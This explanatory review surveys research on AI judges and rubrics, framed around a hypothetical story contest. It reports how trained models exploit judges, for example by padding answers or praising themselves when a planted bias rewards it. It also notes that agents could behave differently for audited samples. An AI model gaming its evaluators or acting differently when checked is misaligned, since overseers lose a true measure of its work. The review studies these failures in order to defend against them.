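The judges looked much more alike in an ordinary accuracy test. On medical answers marked by human experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The three reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9. An organiser who saw only these figures might reasonably choose the cheaper judge. The reference judges were no closer to the human experts than the strong judge was, so some of the strong judge's apparent errors may have been the reference judges' mistakes.

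### A warning sign inside the model

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without reference judges, when training stops helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. The better the model has learned to write such answers without being given the rubric, the less the probability changes when the rubric is removed.

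With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the reference judges' scores peaked, while the training score kept rising to the end. An organiser could stop training when the difference stops shrinking, but measuring it requires the model's internal probabilities, which outside entrants to a contest might not provide.

In the same test, the model scored much higher when it could read the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the reference judges when it could see the criteria. Without them, it never scored above 0.38 while being trained against the weak judge. If a contest publishes its rubric, high scores in the first round may therefore show only that the agents can follow the listed criteria.

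### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate judge can only check what is in the rubric. To study what rubrics omit, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained against the strong judge with answers from the original model. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

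Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This is probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria that an answer could meet by containing a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or other unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or tedious.

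*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric has criteria for a brief answer limited to the age range, but also for a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the condition that each appear at least twice. A model can earn most of the points by writing a long answer.

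The comparison has weaknesses. Even the judges without the rubric had criteria, since their instructions named qualities such as conciseness and told them to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That is sensible for medical advice, but it would have favoured the original model. Each training set-up was also run only once, and the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline is a correlation. The HealthBench results are consistent with that link. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to penalising unwanted content, and the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points there.

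### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so Wang and colleagues deliberately added known biases to their scoring. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The model trained on the combined score, but the researchers recorded both parts and could see when the bonus began to replace real improvement.

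They tested four features (certain words, a rigid format, blessings and self-praise) on medical questions and general instruction-following. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the time available. Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the rigid format, which the model managed only 66% of the time even when directly asked for it.

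A bias towards self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On an instruction-following test, it scored 23.7 with the bonus and 33.3 without it.

The second decline did not show up on Arena-Hard, a different test in which an AI judge compares answers in pairs. The instruction-following model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may match that judge's preferences. A reference judge can fail in the same way if it shares the training judge's preferences.

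The researchers also built an AI agent to find when exploitation had begun, using only the questions, answers, rubrics and combined scores. It found the exploitation in all six runs and placed the start an average of 20 steps from the researchers' own estimate. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six. A single answer that praises itself can look harmless, but the change is obvious when hundreds of early and late answers are compared. But each run had only one planted bias, and real judges have many at once.

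### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tracked how quality rose and fell as they trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions outside the training set, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run, so they used it only for these tests.

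On the medical test, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. In science, the reference score dropped from 67.5% to roughly 46% at step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for reward models. By the end, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the maximum length.

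The proposed remedy is to base the reward at each training step on a new random subset of at least three rubric criteria, though the judge still checks them all. The reward uses the same subset for all 16 answers to a question, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change the average relative size of an answer's advantage over the others, but it makes the advantage less dependable. Suppose one story leads its rivals by 3 points because only it meets a criterion weighted 3, and another leads by 3 points because only it meets three criteria weighted 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both stories lead by 1.5 points on average, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in eight. Random dropping should therefore slow the spread of tricks that satisfy a single criterion more than it slows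 broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the largest model's reference score in science rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, the score rose by 2 points for the largest model and 3 for a smaller one. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than the ordinary rubric.

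If two criteria are nearly equivalent, dropping only one has little effect. Dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Random dropping slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the largest model's reference score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak. The peaks were similar with and without dropping. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a science score of 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that remained later in training with dropping. But an organiser needs a reference judge or some other warning sign to know when to stop.

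The smaller gains are also uncertain because nearly every result comes from one training run. The exception is a medium-sized model in medicine, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, 3 points above the 23.2% without dropping, but the repeat scored only 23.1%. Random dropping also can't help with a quality that the rubric never mentions, since it only removes criteria.

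### Attacking a rubric before using it

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding omissions in a rubric before training starts. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

The method first has an AI attacker write an answer that is meant to meet every criterion in the rubric but contains a serious fault. If the answer gets full marks, a separate AI judge checks whether the fault is real and substantially lowers the quality. If so, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing agent finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, but ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted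 revision.

RubricArmor's finished rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on pairs where one answer was known to be better, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The pairs came from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, safety and general chat. On one of these tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

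Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing complete answers. The rubric may already rule out a fault that the attacker only imagines, and changing the rubric to prevent it can penalise good answers.

The team then used the rubrics to train three models and measured each in five ways. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. On a test that corrects for length, it raised the smallest model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method reached 22.8%. The correction matters because longer answers are a common way to exploit a rubric. But an AI judge decided the wins, and the team did not track the scores during training to see whether they peaked and fell.

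Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge who confirms the faults can make mistakes that end up in the rubric. Such mistakes should be rare for a question about Paris, but in a story contest the attacker might write a story with an unexplained ending, and the judge might call this a serious fault. The repaired rubric would then penalise every ambiguous ending in the contest.

### From medical answers to fiction

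None of these experiments tested fiction. Most used medical and scientific answers, and the rest used instruction-following, mathematics, programming or ordinary chatbot requests. The closest evidence is a general writing test that Wang and colleagues gave their models. The original model scored 4.5, and after training on medical rubrics it scored 4.1 without a planted bias and 3.3 with the planted bonus for self-praise. These scores show a side effect of medical training, not the effect of a rubric for stories.

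The judge's errors would probably carry over to stories, because criteria for stories tend to be less precise than criteria for medical facts. But treating implied content as stated is not always an error in fiction, since a good story can make it clear that the keeper is lonely without using the word. A lenient judge may credit loneliness that isn't there, while a strict one will favour stories in which the keeper says he is lonely. Using a strict judge to select stories could therefore produce blunter ones, even though its individual verdicts are easy to defend.

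The fixed length of 1,000 words prevents the most obvious symptom, since stories can't triple in length as the medical answers did, but the pressure to include things would remain. The medical rubrics in the dropout experiment averaged about 30 criteria, which would leave a 1,000-word story about 33 words for each. Agents would learn to fit in every required element, and the stories might read like lists. Criteria that reward leaving things out could help, but someone has to think of them, and the AI-written criteria in Meta's tests tended to reward including things.

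A harder problem is that a story's merits depend on one another, which a weighted sum cannot represent. For example, plain prose might suit a quiet plot and extravagant prose a wild one, while the mixed combinations fail. If the rubric gives *a* points for plain prose and *b* points for a quiet plot, a quiet story in plain prose earns *a* + *b*. It should beat a wild story in plain prose, which earns *a*, so *b* must be positive. But a wild story in extravagant prose, which earns nothing, should beat a quiet story in extravagant prose, which earns *b*, so *b* must also be negative, and no weights can satisfy both conditions.

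The organiser could add a criterion that the prose suits the plot, but applying it requires judging the whole story, which again depends on the judge's taste. As such criteria cover more of a story's quality, the rubric becomes more like asking for an overall mark.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also faults the weighted sum, and groups criteria into dimensions that must hold jointly. In a simple version for stories, the points for the keeper's desire and for the ending would count only if the story had both, so physical details could not make up for a missing ending. This handles merits that depend on each other, but someone still has to know in advance which ones do, and an original story may work because it breaks the usual connection.

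Some evidence from outside fiction also favours an overall verdict. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a single mark given with the rubric in view beat the weighted sum, and in JudgmentBench, comparisons beat rubrics. Judging every criterion correctly might still not settle which story is better, just as the copy-editors' agreement about faulty passages did not settle which texts were "slop".

In a story contest, rubrics are probably more useful for rejecting failures than for choosing winners. A missing lighthouse or an unfinished plot is a fault in nearly any entry, and readers can compare the stories that pass. The separate verdicts are also worth recording. Suppose the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because nearly every story now has three physical details and no stock phrases. Only the separate verdicts would show that the endings are no better than before.

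## Evaluators and critics that adapt to the work they judge

In most of the experiments with reward models and rubrics, the judge stayed the same while the model it scored kept learning, which gave the model plenty of time to find the judge's errors. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which AI agents that write scientific papers evolved against an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation test, so it could no longer tell a better writer from a worse one.

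*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect checkers, reports that learned checkers become less accurate as the model being trained changes. It also finds that training stalls or collapses when the model can exploit false approvals, while random errors mostly slow training down. This matches the difference between *B* and *e* in the earlier equations, although most of the evidence comes from mathematics and one family of models.

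An evaluator that changes freely can drift by reinforcing its own preferences. Suppose the organiser retrains the AI judge after each round on the stories that won. If the first winners are slightly ornate, the retrained judge will score ornate prose a little higher, and the next winners will be more ornate still. Scores rise and the judge's verdicts match the results, but no reader has influenced either. Dropping rubric criteria at random avoids this drift, but it can only vary criteria that somebody has already written. To adapt safely, the evaluator needs a fixed reference outside the retraining loop, usually an *anchor set*, a collection of works with trusted human or objective verdicts.

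### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The method's name combines two ideas. In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Iacob and colleagues replace the proof with tests. Their search builds an archive of workspaces, each containing the code and instructions for a writer, a reviewer and a *meta-agent* that edits the workspace. At each step, the search either makes an edited copy of a workspace or tests an existing one on a single task. For scientific papers, it works as follows:

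1. The search freezes one reviewer for a period called an *epoch*. This reviewer accepts or rejects every paper the writers produce.
2. Meanwhile, the search tests rival reviewers on an anchor set of 100 human-written papers with known decisions, 50 of them acceptances and 50 rejections.
3. At the end of the epoch, the rival with the best anchor score takes over, but only if it beats the frozen reviewer. A tie changes nothing.
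4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers, the writers and any scores from other sources.
5. The AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted form an *adversarial pool*. From then on, rival reviewers also earn points for rejecting these papers.

A reviewer gains nothing by being lenient with the writer in its own workspace, because only the anchor set and the pool count towards its promotion. The score is set low enough that the reviewer's true accuracy should exceed it with 95% probability. A rival that judges 9 of its first 10 papers correctly scores about 0.64, while a reviewer that judges 80 out of 100 correctly scores about 0.73, so a rival can't take over just because of a lucky start.

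Erasure prevents a judge's preferences from affecting the ranking after that judge is replaced. Without it, a story that ranked first under a judge that favored ornate prose would keep its high marks under the next judge. When the researchers switched erasure off, the ranking of the archive hardly changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above).

The Red Queen search's archive is just as important. It keeps every agent, and the search scores an agent again if it returns to it. The story contest discards ninety agents in every round, so a better evaluator in round 20 could not recover a good agent that an earlier evaluator rejected in round 3.

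Scoring everything again after each replacement could take a lot of work, so the intervals between checkpoints double. For a contest with 5,000 verdicts, this limits the rescoring to 10,000 more. But each epoch then lasts about as long as all the previous ones together, so agents have the most time to exploit the current evaluator late in a contest, when they are likely to be best at it.

### What a replacement can lose

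Let *A*(*e*) be evaluator *e*'s true score on the anchor set, and suppose that every estimated score is within η of the true one. If the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

*A*(new) ≥ *A*(old) − 2η.

In the worst case, luck raised the new evaluator's estimate by η and lowered the old one's by the same amount. With η at 3 points, a replacement can lower the anchor score by at most 6 points. If the search has tested every candidate on the whole anchor set, η is zero and the anchor score can only rise.

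This guarantee covers only the anchor works. For an evaluator with 80% accuracy, a score on 100 works estimates its accuracy on similar works with a standard error of 4 points. If 50 equally good evaluators compete, the top scorer's result will overstate its accuracy by about 9 points, which is another case of the winner's curse.

The adversarial pool weakens the guarantee further, because it changes the test. Half of a reviewer's score then comes from accepting good anchor papers, a quarter from rejecting bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting the pool. The bound gains another term, δ, for the largest difference that a change of pool makes to any reviewer's score:

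*A*′(new) ≥ *A*(old) − 2η − δ,

where *A*′ is the score on the new test. From one pool to the next, δ can be as large as 25 points.

The search also can't identify which papers in the pool the old reviewer was wrong to accept, so it counts them all as mistakes. Suppose 40% of the pool is good. A reviewer that judges every paper correctly will reject only 60% of the pool and score 0.90. A reviewer that judges human papers equally well but rejects everything written by AI will score 1.00, so the search will choose it. That reviewer would be useless in a contest where AI agents write every story, because it would reject them all.

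### Papers that no person rated

No benchmark can score a newly written paper, so Iacob and colleagues used a panel of four AI reviewers to compare the writers after the search. Each writer produced 100 papers. The baseline writer came from a similar search with a fixed evaluator.

| AI reviewer | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Co-evolved writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
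| Published prompt from the company Sakana | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from an earlier search method | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Adversarial reviewer from the Red Queen search | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 29% | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The average acceptance rate for AI papers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. Finding the best writer took about five times as much computation as finding the baseline writer, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8% with nearly the same computation as the baseline. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but without it the average still rose from 25.7% to 43.7%.

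No human reviewed any of the generated papers, so the increase shows that the new writer is better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some that took no part in its evolution, but not that its papers are better. The panel accepted the co-evolved writer's papers more often than the human ones, half of which had actually been accepted. The AI papers may have been better than a typical human submission, or the panel may have shared the bias towards AI text found in other AI judges. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so their agreement is weak evidence against a shared bias.

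In a similar experiment with mathematical proofs, the ranking of two systems depended on which graders were on the panel. The co-evolved proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the co-evolved writer scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

### A reviewer equally strict on AI and human work

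The adversarial pool changed the reviewer. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The adversarial reviewer accepted 29 to 31% of the co-evolved writers' papers and 32% of the human-written papers. It was instructed to require a clear contribution, sound methods and evidence for every claim, and not to be swayed by fluent writing. The reviewer it replaced had more forgiving instructions. Both versions had appeared early in the search, and the pool determined which one was selected.

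The stricter reviewer was also less accurate, making the right decision on 80% of the human test papers, compared with 84% for its predecessor and 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Its acceptance rate and accuracy together imply that it accepted only one of the 50 bad human papers but rejected 19 of the 50 good ones. These mistaken rejections would do the most harm in a selector if they fell mainly on unusual work.

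Equal acceptance rates are also a fair standard only if the AI papers and the human papers are equally good. Having people judge a few dozen of the AI papers would help settle whether they are.

### Adapting without trusted verdicts

An organiser without an anchor set can still let the evaluator adapt, but the gain seems smaller. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the Red Queen method that replaced the labelled anchors with observations made during the task. On 600 office tasks, it succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for a fixed evaluator choosing the best of six attempts. That difference is small, since results varied by about two percentage points between runs. A search with access to the benchmark's real scores reached 42.6%.

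Lin and colleagues' own method reached 37.0%. It has the current evaluator and a proposed replacement inspect the same new attempts and report their evidence. A fixed AI reviewer then compares the reports in both orders, and the replacement takes over only if its report wins both times. This works for a spreadsheet because an evaluator can open the file and check the figures. For a story, the evidence would mostly be quotations, and the choice between two readings of them would depend on the fixed reviewer's taste.

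*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) adapts the rubric instead. It freezes the writing model while training another model to write criteria for the current answers, then freezes the criteria model and trains the writing model on the resulting scores. The criteria model gets a higher reward for criteria that some current answers meet and others don't. This would help late in a story contest, when nearly every story meets the original criteria. But a criterion such as "set in winter" might also divide the stories evenly without measuring their quality, so the method needs another check, and it also applies the new criteria to a separate anchor set.

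Few of these experiments involve fiction. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does train a critic and a writer together on creative writing, but one of its main tests uses scores from the benchmark's official evaluator. An improvement on that test could again mean only that the writer has become better at getting high scores from one fixed judge.

### RLAC and its adversarial critic

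An adaptive critic can also look for the weakest point in a work instead of scoring the whole. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains such a critic and a generator, both language models, against each other. In one experiment, the generator writes a short biography, and the critic picks one claim that it expects to be wrong. An outside program then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns a point if the claim is wrong, and otherwise the generator does. Both models are trained on these results.

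The reasoning is that a text meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

all criteria met = min over *c* of *R*(*c*),

where *R*(*c*) is 1 if the text meets criterion *c* and 0 if it doesn't. A critic that could always find a failure when there was one would make the other checks unnecessary. A real critic sometimes misses, but it improves with training.

In eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct when the generator was trained with the critic, which needed about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact needed 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

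The critic has to keep learning. In a test with a smaller model, a frozen critic led to slightly higher accuracy than an adaptive one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by including less information, with an average of 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In a programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds, while an adaptive critic's share stayed above 39%.

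The outside checker is just as necessary. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. They mention stories as a possible future use but didn't test them. A critic could point out that the keeper's lamp is already broken when he lights it, and a checker could confirm this from the text. But if the critic says the ending is sentimental, the checker must be a reader or an AI judge, and the judge's bias can again affect the result.

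Using the lowest criterion score as the overall score also works better for catching faults than for judging merits. One false fact makes a biography wrong, but a story may still be the best in the contest despite a clumsy paragraph. Under this rule, a dull story with no flaws beats a brilliant one with a few weak passages.

### Debate

In a debate, one AI model argues for an answer, another can argue against it, and a judge less able than either decides who is right. The arguments are meant to reduce a large question to a smaller one that the judge can check. Similarly, Arun and colleagues' referee settles a dispute over a long computation by repeating a single operation. In a debate about a story, the critic might argue that the ending fails because it depends on a letter not mentioned earlier. The judge can search the story for the letter without forming an opinion of the whole.

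*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer was correct. In the baseline, it received only the stronger model's defence of its answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The improvement came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, the most damaging error for a selector.

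Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In a story contest, debate would therefore require little extra work, only one critique per story.

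People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed debates about scientific and technological discoveries, where the questions also had right answers. Weaker AI models did not correct their judgments in the same way.

A disagreement about taste may not depend on any smaller claim that could settle it. In the letter example, the judge can establish that the letter appears from nowhere, but one reader may find this careless and another mysterious, and the debate leaves that disagreement unresolved. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, asked 115 readers to judge stories immediately and again after reflection. Different qualities mattered at each stage, and they concluded that readers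 do not simply add up separate merits. Reflection also substantially changed both the ratings and how much readers agreed. A debater could therefore win several smaller arguments about a story without settling how creative readers will find it.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) collects seven times as many AI verdicts as usual in its creative-writing tests to average out noise, but it warns that the "true" ranking of creative works is not always well defined.

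The debaters' opinions can also affect the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found, according to its full title, that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both debaters prefer polished, conventional prose, the one defending a strange story will tend to make the weaker case, whatever the story's merits.

### Testing judges on what the search produces

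An adaptive evaluator can improve on its anchor set without improving on the works it has to judge. Iacob and colleagues could check this in a programming experiment, where AI reviewers judged proposed software changes and tests showed which ones worked. One reviewer took over after raising the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36, but during the search it accepted 92% of the changes that worked and 92% of those that didn't. Only the last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, could tell them apart, and not very well. It accepted 35% of the working changes and 21% of the others.

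This also makes one of the paper's main results harder to interpret. The best coding agent from the Red Queen search solved 23 of the 28 final test tasks (82.1%), while the baseline solved 21 (75.0%). The agent also emerged when the reviewers in use at the time were still accepting nearly everything, so their verdicts can explain little of its advantage.

A checker's accuracy on a fixed sample is a poor guide in other settings too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this accuracy predicts the direction of training only coarsely, and mentions a much more accurate checker that improved the trained model by just 0.8 points. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robots' behaviour and found three ways of measuring a judge: its agreement with people, the performance of the system it trains, and its behaviour when that system tries to exploit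 it.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, propose a measure that applies directly to a search. The organiser has an independent evaluator check a random sample of the works that the judge accepted, and reports the share that should have failed. This share can be very different from the error rate on a fixed sample. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good stories and 10% of bad ones. If half the stories in a test sample are good, 10% of the accepted ones will be bad. If only a tenth of the stories in the search are good, half of the accepted ones will be bad, even though the judge's error rates are the same. A selector then makes this worse by copying the kinds of bad story that the judge accepts.

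The organiser can also test the judge before the search begins. Li and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark whose developers tell an AI agent to pass the tests without doing the tasks. If the agent succeeds, they hold the tests back until they have fixed the checker. A story judge could be tested in the same way, by having an agent try to get high marks for deliberately empty stories. This would reveal some weaknesses early, but a search lasting fifty rounds would probably expose others.

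### The limits of an anchor set

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor set lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the standards it reflects. In a story contest, the anchor set might contain 100 stories with readers' verdicts. If only three are experimental, an evaluator that misjudges all three loses 3 points, less than the standard error of its score. Such an evaluator could easily be promoted and then reject every experimental story in the contest.

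The adversarial pool doesn't solve this problem, because it adds only works that the evaluator accepted. If the evaluator rejects a good story, the method doesn't reveal the mistake. To find such stories, the organiser would need people to read a sample of the rejected ones.

An anchor set also becomes outdated. An ending that readers found fresh when they judged it may seem tired after hundreds of agents have imitated it, but an evaluator still earns points for approving it. Updating the set takes fairly little time. At four minutes a story, five people can each read 20 new stories in less than seven hours combined. If the new stories come from the current contest, the evaluator is also tested on the search's own output. But every update changes the test, so the organiser has to retest the current evaluator and its rivals before comparing them. Even an updated set can't include verdicts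 on a kind of story that nobody has written yet.

Scores from different epochs are not comparable either, because they come from different evaluators. Iacob and colleagues therefore named a best paper writer only within each epoch, then used the fixed panel to compare these writers. A story contest with six epochs would likewise produce six winners. To choose between them, the organiser would need an evaluator that had not helped select any of them.

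## Audits and layered schemes

An *audit* combines a fast automatic judge with slower but trusted readers. The judge scores everything, and the readers mark a small random sample to measure how far off the judge is. The organiser can use the result to correct the scores or to punish cheats, though for stories correction works much better.

### Correcting a judge with fifty readings

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. To estimate an average, they add a correction to the average prediction:

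estimated quality = mean of the judge's scores over all works + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the audited works.

Suppose each of the hundred agents now writes ten stories per round, and the judge's 1,000 scores average 8.0. Readers mark 50 of the stories. Their marks average 1.2 points below the judge's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The estimated quality is 8.0 − 1.2, or 6.8. The 95% margin of error, which comes almost entirely from the audit, is 1.96 × 1.5/√50, or about 0.4 points either way.

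The method doesn't require an accurate judge, but a poor one widens the margin of error. The judge saves work only if the differences between its scores and the readers' marks vary less than the marks themselves. If the marks have a standard deviation of 2, fifty readings without a judge would give a margin of 0.55, and matching the audit's margin would take about 89 readings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's scores by an adjustable weight in both parts of the formula. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the readers' average. For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

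*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human marks is at least 0.4. At that level, auditing 50 stories out of 1,000 and combining the results with the judge's scores is as informative as about 81 human readings alone. At 0.2, the figure is about 62 in theory, and in the worst simulated cases the gain nearly disappeared. Late in a contest, the judge could fall well below 0.2, as Fein and colleagues' reward model did on AI-written stories.

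A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, new instructions make an AI writing tool's feedback 1.5 points better out of 25, but also shorter. The judge gives longer feedback higher marks, so it finds no improvement, even though its agreement with human marks is 0.83 on a standard measure. Fifteen human-marked answers for each version are enough to correct the estimated improvement to 1.43 points.

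*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the different calculation needed for a judge that only passes or fails stories. The readers' verdicts show how often the judge passes good stories and how often it passes bad ones. In the paper's illustration, these rates are 90% and 30%. If such a judge passes 60% of all entries, half are good, because (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 0.5.

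### A random sample, drawn after submission

Fifty stories can represent 1,000 only if the organiser chooses them at random. Auditing only the agents that won, which the organiser will copy, would give a misleading estimate of the judge's average error. In the early round from the breeder's equation, the winners' scores exceed their quality by an average of 1.46 points, mostly because of lucky noise. The judge is right on average across all the stories, so subtracting 1.46 points from every score would make the scores too low on average. An organiser who wants separate figures for winners and losers can draw a random sample from each group.

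The organiser should draw the sample only after the agents have submitted their stories and the judge has scored them. An agent that knew which stories the readers would mark could write those for the readers and the rest for the judge. The audit would then find only a small difference between the readers' scores and the judge's, and the correction would be too small. Provers in cryptographic proofs have to commit before they learn what will be checked for the same reason. The organiser can publish a fingerprint of all the stories and scores, then choose the sample using random numbers from a later public lottery draw. Entrants can then confirm that nobody picked the stories by hand.

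Readers should not know the judge's score or which agent wrote the story. Arawjo also warns developers not to tune the judge on the audited stories. Even informal changes to its instructions can make it fit those stories better than the rest, so the audit will underestimate the judge's errors.

### A separate audit for each lineage

If the organiser subtracts 1.2 points from every score, the same agents still win. To change the result, the organiser must find out which agents the judge overrates. Suppose the 1,000 stories come equally from two *lineages*, or groups of agents each descended from a single original agent. One lineage writes ornate prose and the other writes plainly.

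| | Ornate lineage | Plain lineage | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 8.4 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Mean of human − judge | −2.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Estimated quality | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Applying a single correction of −1.2 to both lineages would leave the ornate one ahead, 7.2 to 6.4. Correcting each lineage separately puts the plain one ahead by 0.8 points. If readers mark 25 stories from each lineage, the margin of error is 0.7 points, so the lead is just large enough to be convincing. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per group and treats 15 as the minimum.

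Real scoring systems also favour some producers over others. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, studied an automatic score for Chinese-to-English translations. The score had agreed with human ratings better than any rival, but a score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best translation system and −10.2 for the worst (ratings closer to zero are better). The automatic score therefore overrated the worst of the 15 systems, ranking it 12th.

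Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated an AI judge against trusted scores for one chatbot's answers, then used small samples to test whether the calibration worked for four other chatbots. It worked for three, but the calibrated judge overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. When a calibration fails this test, their method requires either a new calibration or reporting no absolute score. The trusted scores came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a difference between two AI judges.

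### The price of deterrence

An audit can also discourage cheating if auditors punish the cheats they catch. The basic condition is

audit rate × detection chance × penalty > expected gain from cheating.

Suppose cheating on a story gains 10 points, the organiser audits 5% of stories, and an auditor detects 60% of the cheating in them. The chance of catching a cheat is 3%. A cheat who is caught loses the 10 points, so the expected gain is 0.97 × 10, or 9.7 points, and the penalty must exceed 9.7/0.03, or about 323 points, to deter cheating. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that may misreport their reasoning, if honest and dishonest reports take the same resources to produce.

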